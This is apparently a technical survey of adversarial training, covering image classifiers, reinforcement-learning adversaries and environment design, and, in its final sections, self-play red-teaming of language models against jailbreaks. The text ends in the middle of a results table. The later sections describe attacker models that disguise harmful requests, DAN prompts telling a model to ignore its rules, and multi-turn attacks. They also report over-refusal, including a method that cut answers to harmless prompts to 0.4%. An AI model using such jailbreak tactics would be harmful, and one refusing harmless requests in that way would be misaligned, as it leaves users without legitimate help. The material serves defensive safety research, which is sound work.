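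The earlier results for attackers who cross between animals and vehicles came from a ResNet18. Ehrenberg and colleagues also tested a VGG network and a vision transformer (ViT), and repeated the experiment on GTSRB, a collection of German road signs whose 43 classes they grouped by type. The table compares strategic with adversarial training, in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the chance of an all-out attacker at which both methods have the same expected accuracy under attack.

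| Data and network | Gain if the belief is right | Loss if the attacker is all-out | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 13.0 | 14.3 | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 12.9 | 20.2 | 39% |
| Road signs, VGG | 8.0 | 7.1 | 53% |
| Road signs, ResNet18 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 55% |
| Road signs, ViT | 9.4 | 13.1 | 42% |

In all five cases, strategic training was also 1.1 to 12.6 points more accurate on unaltered images. A defender who cares more about average accuracy than the worst case could therefore prefer strategic training even when quite unsure about the attacker's goal.

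Some of the gain may come from a better training attack, though. Strategic training used attacks aimed at particular labels, while adversarial training used ordinary PGD, which can miss errors that targeted attacks find. In the road-sign results, an ordinarily trained VGG network was 5.8% accurate against attackers who wanted a sign of the same type, but 15.4% accurate against PGD, which was meant to represent an all-out attacker. An all-out attacker could have used the same changes as the more limited attackers, so PGD must have missed some errors.

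Even under the all-out attack, a ResNet18 trained against same-type attackers was 61.7% accurate, compared with 53.9% for one trained with adversarial training. If the attacks were exact and the optimisation perfect, adversarial training would do at least as well on the same training data. A fairer test would use the same targeted attack in adversarial training, with every wrong label as a target.

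Ehrenberg and colleagues also tested less extreme mistakes about the attacker's goal. They split a network's training between the easiest single-target attacker, whose targets were mostly in the other group, and random single-target attackers. They tested it against the most harmful attacker who still wanted to cross between animals and vehicles. When the random attackers' share reached about 70%, the network did slightly better than an adversarially trained one, even though the defender had only the general kind of attacker right and not its specific targets.

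## Adversaries that must leave the task solvable

Strategic training narrows the attacker's goal because real attackers do not gain from every error. Sometimes a defender also has to restrain the attacker so that the learner can learn. An adversary rewarded only for the learner's loss does best by making the task impossible. Every attempt then fails, so the learner cannot tell which attempts were better.

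### Attacks that stop at the first error

In image classification, the limit on the attack's size should keep the task solvable, since a horse still looks like a horse after a change of 8/255. But an attack can still be too strong for the model at its current stage of training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, point out that PGD keeps altering an image after the model has misclassified it, until the model's representation of an attacked horse lies among those of unaltered deer. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of one of its last layers. The classes were clearly separate for unaltered images but heavily mixed under 20-step PGD. Attacks that stopped at the first error caused much less mixing.

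Their method, friendly adversarial training (FAT), trains on the least harmful change that still causes an error:

$$\delta_F = \arg\min_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,x+\delta,y) - \min_{j} L(\theta,x+\delta,j) \ge \rho.$$

The constraint requires the model to score a wrong label above the correct one by a margin $\rho > 0$. With cross-entropy and $\rho = 0.1$, the wrong label must be at least 1.11 times as probable as the correct one. If no allowed change meets the constraint, FAT uses the change with the highest loss, as standard training does.

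In practice, FAT runs PGD, checks the model's prediction after every step and stops $\tau$ steps after the first error. If the first error comes at the third step, $\tau = 0$ keeps that image and $\tau = 1$ takes a fourth step. Setting $\tau$ to the full number of steps gives standard adversarial training. Early in training, a few steps are enough to cause an error, so the attacks are weak and take little compute. They grow stronger as the model improves, without a schedule.

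The FAT attacker lowers the same loss as the defender, but its attack is still a best response in the min-max game over the error count, because every successful attack does equal harm by that measure. FAT breaks the tie between successful attacks in the defender's favour, like the optimistic rule in bilevel problems. The loss at $\delta_F$ is also still an upper bound on the error count, as the loss is in standard training. Both arguments hold only if the search finds an error whenever one exists, which neither early-stopped nor ordinary PGD can guarantee.

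Zhang and colleagues trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 and compared them with published results for standard training and TRADES. The C&W attack in the table uses a margin-type loss.

| Training | Training limit | Clean | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
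| TRADES with FAT | 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| TRADES with FAT | 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

At the usual limit, FAT adds about two points of clean accuracy and leaves robustness nearly unchanged. The FAT paper concludes that robustness need not compromise accuracy on unaltered images. That claim is too strong, because the wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on such images with ordinary training. The comparison also lacks a test as demanding as AutoAttack.

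FAT helps more when the attack set is large. In a smaller network, the robust accuracy of standard training dropped sharply once the training limit exceeded about 15/255, while FAT with $\tau = 3$ maintained its accuracy up to about 23/255.

### The zero-sum baseline in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and the total reward from one attempt is called its return. An adversary in this setting may control the agent's surroundings as well as its input, so it is often able to make success impossible.

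In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted simulated robots to cope with conditions that differ from training, such as a slippery floor. They treated such differences as extra forces and trained an adversary to apply the most damaging ones, for example to a walking robot's feet. At each moment the learner receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$. The learner trains for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trains against a fixed learner, and this repeats.

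Even without any disturbance, the best policy from this method scored higher than the best ordinary one on two tasks (5,444 against 5,093 for a running robot, and 5,854 against 5,418 for a walking one). On the other three tasks, the scores were about equal. Across 50 training runs per task, the method's policies also performed better when mass and friction changed.

These results depend on limiting the adversary's force. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent success. The experimenter therefore has to guess how much force leaves the task solvable.

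In simulated driving, *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that zero-sum training led to poor safety and efficiency, probably because the adversary became too strong for the learner to recover. The best method added a cooperative reward for the adversary and averaged over the players' past strategies, so changing the reward alone may not have been enough. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) keeps opposed rewards but gives both players a bonus for acting randomly, partly because the equilibrium of the original game is hard to find.

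### PAIRED pays the adversary in regret

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, a method that changes the adversary's reward to the learner's regret, which is the best achievable return on a task minus the learner's return. Nobody knows the best achievable return in advance, so PAIRED estimates it with a second agent. One round of training on mazes works as follows.

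1. A neural network, the designer, places a starting point, a goal and up to 50 blocks on a 13-by-13 grid.
2. The learner and the second agent each attempt this maze several times.
3. PAIRED subtracts the learner's average score from the second agent's best score. The difference is the estimated regret.
4. The designer and the second agent update their policies to raise the regret, and the learner updates its policy to lower it.

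A zero-sum designer earns the negative of the learner's score instead. Three mazes show the difference:

| Maze | Second agent's score | Learner's score | Zero-sum designer earns | PAIRED designer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Easy | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The PAIRED designer builds the hard maze rather than the impossible one that the zero-sum designer builds. Once the learner also scores 1 on the hard maze, the PAIRED designer has to find something harder.

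PAIRED also favours the easiest maze that the learner still fails, because the score rewards speed. An agent that reaches the goal at step $M$ of at most $T$ scores $1 - 0.9M/T$. With $T = 250$, the second agent scores 0.91 on a maze it solves in 25 steps and 0.55 on one it solves in 125. If the learner fails both, the shorter maze produces more regret.

This game is still zero-sum, with regret as the payoff. Dennis and colleagues treat the designer and the second agent as a single player who gains exactly what the learner loses. If this player and the learner each play a best response to the other, the learner's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. The proof assumes that the designer and the second agent coordinate perfectly. Without coordination, an equilibrium guarantees only that the learner does at least as well as the second agent on every task, which is a low standard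 if the second agent is weak.

The learner can train on its ordinary score or on regret. For a given maze and second agent, the two differ by an amount the learner can't control, so its best response is the same. In practice regret is a noisier signal, and the two agents learned to solve longer mazes when both trained on ordinary scores, although the agents in the transfer tests below trained on regret.

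Minimising worst-case regret can lead to a very different choice from maximising the worst-case return. In an example by Dennis and colleagues, a score near 100 is a success and a score near 0 is a failure:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Policy B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Min-max chooses policy A because A scores one point higher than B on Task 2, even though Task 2 is impossible and A never succeeds at any task. Minimax regret chooses B. More generally, minimax regret always selects a policy that succeeds at every solvable task, provided that such a policy exists and that any two successes, or any two failures, differ less in score than a success and a failure do.

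To test transfer, Dennis and colleagues trained five agents with each method and gave each agent ten attempts at human-designed mazes. On a labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% after zero-sum training and none after training on random mazes. On another difficult maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts, and the other agents never succeeded. All three methods did well on the easiest test mazes, except that zero-sum training did worse when there were 50 blocks.

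In a separate test, adversaries pushed on the joints of a one-legged hopping robot. The adversaries' maximum strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 training iterations. The zero-sum adversary then drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible, and the robot trained against it performed better with unfamiliar mass and friction.

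### A leader-follower version with adjustable hostility

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, let the user choose how hostile the adversary is. Write $R(\theta,\psi)$ for the learner's expected return when its parameters are $\theta$ and the adversary's are $\psi$, and $V^*(\psi)$ for the highest return anyone could get in the adversary's environment. The learner commits first and solves

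$$\max_\theta R(\theta,\psi^*(\theta)), \qquad \psi^*(\theta)\in\arg\max_\psi G(\theta,\psi),$$

$$G(\theta,\psi) = -\alpha R(\theta,\psi) + (1-\alpha)V^*(\psi).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the adversary is fully hostile. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it maximises half the regret, and with $\alpha = 0$ it chooses the environment with the highest achievable return.

The value of $\alpha$ determines when the adversary earns more from impossible tasks than from solvable ones. Suppose the best achievable return is 1 on solvable tasks and 0 on impossible ones, where the learner also gets 0. The adversary then earns $1-\alpha-\alpha u$ from a solvable task on which the learner scores $u$, and nothing from an impossible one. With $\alpha = 0.6$, it switches to impossible tasks once the learner scores above 2/3 on every solvable one. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or below, it never earns more from impossible tasks.

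The algorithm estimates $V^*$ with an oracle agent, which plays the role of PAIRED's second agent. In each round, the learner and the oracle act in the adversary's current environment. The learner then moves in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta R + \nabla^2_{\theta\psi}G\,\big(-\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}G+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\nabla_\psi R.$$

The second term uses implicit differentiation to account for the adversary's response. $\lambda$ helps make the matrix invertible, and a very large $\lambda$ turns the update into an ordinary one that ignores the response. Next the adversary takes a gradient step on $G$, and the oracle trains in the new environment until it stops improving. The user can also let the algorithm set $\alpha$, in which case it looks for the shortest weighted average of the gradients of the adversary's two terms, the same calculation that DDi uses for tied image attacks.

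Huang and colleagues tested the method on a car that has to merge onto a highway while the adversary controls another car's aggressiveness. After about 20 iterations, a zero-sum adversary had learned to block the main lane, and the learner could only drive to the end of the ramp. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the learner learned to merge and move to the far lane. It earned much higher rewards than the other methods across aggressiveness levels from 0 to 10, with less variation between runs.

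The other task was landing a spacecraft whose engines respond late. Values of 0.4 and 0.5 for $\alpha$ gave robust policies, 0.6 and 1 gave overly cautious ones, and 0 gave fragile ones. Tuning $\alpha$ automatically did about as well as the best fixed values. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5, the full gradient also made training more stable than two methods that ignore the adversary's response. All these results come from five runs per method with small networks, and the matrix of second derivatives would be very slow to compute for large networks.

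Unlike PAIRED, this game is not zero-sum even at $\alpha = 0.5$, because the learner maximises its return and the adversary maximises regret. If both sides chose at the same time, this would not matter. For a learner that commits first it does, as two tasks with best achievable returns of 10 and 5 show:

| | Return on task 1 | Return on task 2 | Adversary's choice | Resulting return | Worst regret |
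|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 6 | 2 | Task 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Policy Q | 9 | 3 | Task 2 | 3 | 2 |

Q is better on both tasks, but the leader prefers P because performing poorly on task 1 keeps the adversary choosing that task, where returns are high. PAIRED's objective selects Q. A real environment does not choose tasks by regret, so the leader gains nothing after deployment from performing poorly on task 1. The two experiments do not test whether leaders do this in practice.

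### When the estimate of regret is wrong

If a maze is solvable but both agents fail it, PAIRED estimates a regret of zero, so the designer gets no reward for building it. Dennis and colleagues had a related problem when they tried a different way of placing blocks. Agents learned to solve paths of only about 2 steps instead of 15, probably because an untrained designer produced mostly impossible mazes.

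Later methods dropped the second agent and scored tasks from the learner's own experience. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) stores high-scoring random tasks and trains the learner on them again, and ACCEL also makes small edits to them. One common score, MaxMC, is the highest return so far on a task minus the learner's prediction of its return, averaged over the attempt. If a learner reliably gets a return of 0.9 on a maze but predicts 0.5, MaxMC gives a regret of 0.4, even though the learner may have mastered the maze.

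In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked such scores on 2,500 robot-navigation tasks, with the learner's success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The MaxMC score rose slightly with the success rate, so training often returned to tasks the learner could already do. Where they could compute true regret, using it worked well.

Sampling for Learnability (SFL) scores tasks by learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the learner's success rate. The score is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.09 at $p = 0.9$, and zero for tasks that the learner always or never solves. SFL repeatedly tries 5,000 random tasks, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and by default draws half of each training batch from them. It outperformed random selection, PLR and ACCEL in four test domains. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted the same score.

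However, using learnability gives up the guarantee on worst-case regret. A solvable task that the learner always fails has the highest possible regret but zero learnability. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this objection and instead trains a classifier to predict which tasks are feasible. In problems where the agent only has to avoid unsafe states, predicting feasibility amounts to estimating the best achievable result directly.

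*TRACED* (2025) tries to repair the regret estimate by adding a term for errors in predicting how the environment will change. It presents a proof that the right weight on this term tightens the worst-case error. But the proof starts from an upper limit on the part of regret that the old estimate missed. If the missing part is well below that limit, adding the full limit overestimates regret, so the proof alone does not establish the improvement.

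In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) introduced a regret estimate called Maximised Negative Advantage, which identified challenging tasks better than earlier estimates. They also rewarded the designer more often, so that it could more easily learn which of its choices made a task hard. The combination consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in large environments.

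### When regret cannot fall

Training can stall even when regret is computed exactly. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a T-shaped maze in which the learner must turn left or right without knowing where the goal is. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1, so the learner can only guess and averages 0. An agent that knew the goal's location would earn 1, so the regret stays at 1 however long the learner trains. Ordinary mazes have a regret of at most 0.9, so the designer keeps choosing T-mazes and the learner never practises the mazes on which it could improve.

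The remedy, ReMiDi, first trains on the tasks with the highest regret. It then freezes the learner's behaviour in the situations that arise in those tasks, removes every task the learner cannot tell apart from them, and repeats the process on the rest. Worst-case regret does not increase, and the learner can still improve on the remaining tasks.

In one experiment, the learner had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. When the answer was hidden, the reward was 10 for the correct lever and −10 for any other, so even the best guesser had a regret of about 19.7. When the answer was visible, the rewards were 1 and −1, so regret was at most 2. Standard regret training gave the learner almost only hidden answers, and the learner failed when it could see the correct lever. With ReMiDi, the learner always chose correctly when the answer was visible and guessed no worse when it was hidden.

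Beukman and colleagues built these tasks to expose the problem, which they note had rarely mattered in earlier benchmarks. ReMiDi also requires knowing which tasks could produce a given series of observations, which is often impractical.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) lists stalled regret among the reasons to consider other scores, including learnability. When a task's only outcomes are success and failure, learnability equals the variance of the return. Learnability does not solve the T-maze problem, because a learner that guesses succeeds half the time, which gives the T-maze the highest possible learnability. Success rates alone cannot distinguish guessing from partial mastery of a task.

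### A comparison on simulated robots

Most of these methods had worked well on mazes and other two-dimensional tasks. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, October 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. The table gives success rates for two of the robots on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, and on structured terrain, such as stairs, that no method used in training.

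| Training terrain | Go1, random | Go1, structured | Barkour, random | Barkour, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random, easy only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Step-by-step difficulty | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| Learnability (SFL variant) | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

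The step-by-step method has no adversary. It makes a piece of terrain harder when at least half the robots succeed on it, and easier when they cover less than half the distance they should. Across all robots and test sets, it was the best method or not significantly worse than the best in 13 of 20 cases, compared with 11 for ACCEL and one for PAIRED. PAIRED did worst even though it simulated twice as many steps to train its second agent.

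Much of the gain on random terrain came from avoiding terrain that was too hard. At full difficulty, the best method solved only 19% of random terrain with Go1 and at most 5% with Barkour. Reducing the training terrain to a tenth of its difficulty was alone enough to raise Go1's success on the random test from 34.9% to 61.6%.

One variant in the benchmark helps to separate the effect of PAIRED's regret estimate from that of its designer network. It selects and edits terrain as ACCEL does but scores it by the difference between the two agents. On random terrain, it reached 33.3% with Go1 and 25.4% with Barkour, far below ACCEL, so the score was a large part of PAIRED's problem on these robots. With a third robot, Spot, the variant beat ACCEL on structured terrain, 21.0% to 17.1%. The rankings for Go1 and Barkour could still change with longer training, because success rates were still rising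 when Gilewicz and colleagues stopped at a billion steps.

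## Language models trained against attackers with separate rewards

A learner gains nothing from an adversary that makes every task unsolvable, and a language model may gain just as little from an attacker that makes it produce gibberish. Paulus and colleagues give this as a reason to abandon the zero-sum game in safety training, while Liu, Jiang and colleagues keep it in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026). Both teams, whose papers appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, train a language model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model answers it.

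A defender can cut the attack success rate to zero by refusing everything, so it must also avoid over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests such as a question about how to kill a Linux process. Liu and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on Llama-3.1-8B. This method attacks a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. Attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 25.9% to 2.3%, but the share of harmless prompts the model answered in XSTest, a test for over-refusal, also fell, from 92.4% to 0.4%.

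Unlike an attacker on images, an attacker on a language model can also cause a wrongful refusal by rewriting a harmless request until it looks dangerous. Both papers count such a refusal as a success for the attacker.

### A zero-sum game with a safety theorem

In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, an attacker $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $y_A$ and a defender $\pi_D$ writes a response $y_D$. A judge model gives the pair a score $r$, and the two sides play

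$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb E\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big].$$

An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. A bare refusal scores 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. The theorem, proved by contradiction, is that if the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe.

1. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt.
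2. An attacker who always sent that prompt would hold the defender's score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium score is −1.
3. A defender who refused everything would score at least 0 against the same attacker. The equilibrium defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

Step 2 relies on the zero-sum assumption, because only then does the attacker's best strategy minimise the defender's score.

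The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the judge rates the response as safe. A model that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem's conclusion. Only the higher scores for helpful answers reward the defender for doing more than refusing.

The proof also treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually sample their answers. Suppose the attacker's best prompts hold the defender to an average score of 0.5. On some other prompt, the defender gives a perfect answer 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time, for an average of 0.8. The attacker has no reason to send this prompt, so the defender loses nothing by leaving the flaw in place. This can be a Nash equilibrium even though some of the defender's answers to that prompt are unsafe.

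*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap by treating the game as sequential. It uses a subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker would never send. If the defender can always refuse and score at least 0, an unsafe response with a negative score is never optimal, so every response the defender might sample is safe. The proof makes no assumption about the attacker's reward, so the guarantee can also hold in a game with separate rewards.

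In practice, all these methods also penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version before safety training. This keeps its text readable but weakens both theorems. With a penalty weight of $\beta$ and a reward of $R$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Any response that the reference model might give still has some probability after training. If an unsafe response scores 1 less than a safe one and $\beta = 0.1$, training divides its odds relative to the safe one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

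### Self-RedTeam's rewards in practice

Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender. It starts from 26,000 seed prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of the prompts of each kind, and the defender responds to the rewritten prompts and to the remaining originals. Both roles reason before they write, and neither sees the other's reasoning.

The working reward differs from the one in the theorem. The defender gains or loses one amount for a harmless or harmful response, and another for refusing or answering correctly. The attacker gets the negative of the total. If both amounts are 1, the rewards are:

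| Prompt | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

Both sides also receive a small reward for following the required format, and the attacker alone receives one for faithfulness. The faithfulness reward is positive if the judge puts the rewritten prompt in the same category as the seed, harmful or harmless, and negative otherwise. Without it, an attacker facing a defender that refuses every harmful prompt would score higher by turning a harmful seed into a harmless request that the defender wrongly refuses, because it would receive 0 instead of −2.

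Because of these extra terms, the two rewards no longer sum to a constant, so Self-RedTeam's game is not exactly zero-sum. The faithfulness term can also change which attack earns the attacker the most reward. Liu and colleagues interpret the terms as soft limits on each side's behavior in an otherwise zero-sum game. This reading is reasonable because the faithfulness term restricts attacks as an attack set would, by requiring a rewritten prompt to make the same request as its seed.

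They add that the theorem applies unchanged to the game with these limits, but the proof needs a small repair. It uses a defender who refuses everything as a fallback, and the limits forbid refusing harmless prompts. A defender who refuses only harmful prompts would work instead, as long as the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### What self-play adds

Liu and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In the table below, "fixed prompts" means that only the defender was trained, on a fixed dataset. "Chat examples" are ordinary conversations mixed into training to preserve the model's general quality. The last row is the full Self-RedTeam method. The first three columns of numbers give attack success rates on disguised harmful prompts. The fourth gives the share of disguised harmless prompts in WildJailbreak that the model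 answered, and the fifth shows how often an automated judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless prompts answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed prompts | 8.3% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Fixed prompts, chat examples | 8.4% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
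| Self-play | 4.6% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play, no private reasoning | 3.1% | 30.8% | 8.2% | 94.8% | 37.7% |
| Self-play, chat examples | 6.4% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

When both training methods included chat examples, self-play lowered attack success on WildJailbreak by 13.3 percentage points compared with fixed prompts, but made no real difference on DAN, a collection of prompts that tell the model to ignore its rules. Adding the chat examples restored the quality of ordinary answers but reversed some of the safety gains from self-play.

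Private reasoning added little for this model but mattered much more for Llama-3.1-8B. With Llama, self-play without reasoning answered only 52.8% of the disguised harmless prompts, compared with 93.6% for the full method. The full method also used chat examples, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

An attacker that keeps learning against a changing defender also finds more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

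The comparison with fixed prompts does not establish why self-play helps. Self-play trains on 50% more samples because it generates new prompts, and some of the benefit may come from training on rewritten prompts, whether or not the attacker that rewrites them is learning.

The improvement carried over to attacks that adapt to the finished model. The success rate of PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly revises its prompt after seeing the response, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. These tests used different judges from the one in training, so overfitting to the training judge can't fully explain the gains.

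### Separate models with nearly opposed rewards

Wen and colleagues argue that when one model plays both attacker and defender, the two roles pull its parameters in opposite directions. Their method, MAGIC, trains two models in turn, holding one fixed while the other learns. MAGIC first trains the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus a term for correct formatting, so the game is very nearly zero-sum.

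On Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC reduced attack success on HarmBench from 36.3% to 5.5%, compared with 23.7% for Self-RedTeam. The model still answered 96.8% of the disguised harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. However, the judge in this test was the model that had supplied the training rewards. In another HarmBench test, with GPT-4o as the judge, PAIR attacks succeeded 44.4% of the time against the original model, 31.9% against Self-RedTeam and 25.3% against MAGIC, so MAGIC's advantage over Self-RedTeam was much smaller.

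Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also trained the attacker and defender as separate models. Their method, AdvGRPO, uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On harmful requests, the attacker earns an attack score $\mathcal A$ between 0 and 1, and the defender earns $1-\mathcal A$. Each also earns further rewards, the attacker for well-written, faithful prompts and the defender for helpful answers to harmless requests. The method normalises each reward separately before combining them, so that none dominates.

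HarmBench attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time against a Qwen2.5-7B defender trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and 4.7% of the time when the same model was trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker. A stronger attacker thus seems to produce a safer defender. But the defender trained against the larger attacker answered fewer of the disguised harmless prompts, 88.8% instead of 95.6%. The attackers also settled on a narrow range of tactics, which Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest may explain why 24.0% of DAN attacks still succeeded.

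### AdvGame's swapped rewards

In AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, the best response to a harmful request is a deflection, which engages with the topic and offers safe, related information without giving the harmful details. On a harmless request, the defender should comply. Under an inverted reward, gibberish would count as the attacker's success on both kinds of request, because it is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for the response that would have been right for the other kind of request:

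| Request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal if inverted | Attacker's goal in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflection | Anything except a good deflection | Compliance |
| Harmless | Compliance | Anything except compliance | Deflection |

The attacker now succeeds by making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The two sides still have opposing interests in whether the defender complies or deflects, but gibberish is bad for both.

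The objection applies only partly to Self-RedTeam's actual rewards. Suppose its judge classifies gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, and the reward amounts are set to 1. Gibberish in reply to a harmful prompt then earns the attacker 0, better than the −2 from a refusal but worse than the 2 from a harmful answer. In reply to a harmless prompt, it earns −2, no more than a proper answer. Inverting AdvGame's own judge would cause a bigger problem, because that judge's instructions put unreadable text in the same lowest band as a direct answer to a harmful request.

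### One round of AdvGame

AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and defender. A third model acts as the judge, usually comparing two texts instead of scoring each one separately.

1. Draw a batch of harmful and harmless seed requests.
2. The attacker writes two prompts for each seed, trying to disguise which kind it is.
3. The judge checks whether each prompt is faithful to its seed.
4. The defender writes two responses to each faithful prompt. It sees only the prompt, not the seed or its category.
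5. The judge picks the better response in each pair, preferring deflection for harmful seeds and compliance for harmless ones.
6. The judge then compares the two prompts for each seed by looking at the better response to each, with the preference reversed. If only one prompt is faithful, it wins. If neither is, the round skips that seed.
7. Both models learn from their pairs of winners and losers.

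When step 6 uses the better response, the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender. In a separate test, this produced a slightly better defender than using an ordinary response did.

In step 7, the main version of AdvGame uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without calculating a numerical reward. For a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$ to a prompt $x$, the defender's loss is

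$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls as the model raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, relative to the reference model. At the start of training the fraction is 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the model doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the fraction becomes 4 and, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.626. The attacker's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of responses.

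AdvGame generates the prompts and responses using running averages of the two models' weights, instead of the latest weights. These averaged models change more smoothly, and AdvGame returns them at the end.

In AdvGame, each side treats the other's text as fixed when it updates, which leaves out the implicit gradient. This does not harm safety in the idealised game. Paulus and colleagues show that the defender's problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt, each with a single best solution. The ideal defender is therefore the same whatever the attacker's reward. Changing that reward matters only because it changes the prompts on which a real, imperfect defender trains.

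This argument assumes that the defender knows the original seed, but a real defender sees only the prompt. If a question about opening a lock could come from a burglar or from someone locked out at home, the best response depends on how often each sends it. AdvGame's attacker has a direct incentive to find such ambiguous prompts.

### AdvGame's results

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the published Self-RedTeam model for Qwen and trained their own Self-RedTeam model for Llama. The first three columns of numbers are again attack success rates, judged by GPT-4o, and the last two are the shares of harmless prompts answered.

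| Model and training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless, WildJailbreak | Harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 100.0% | 82.4% |
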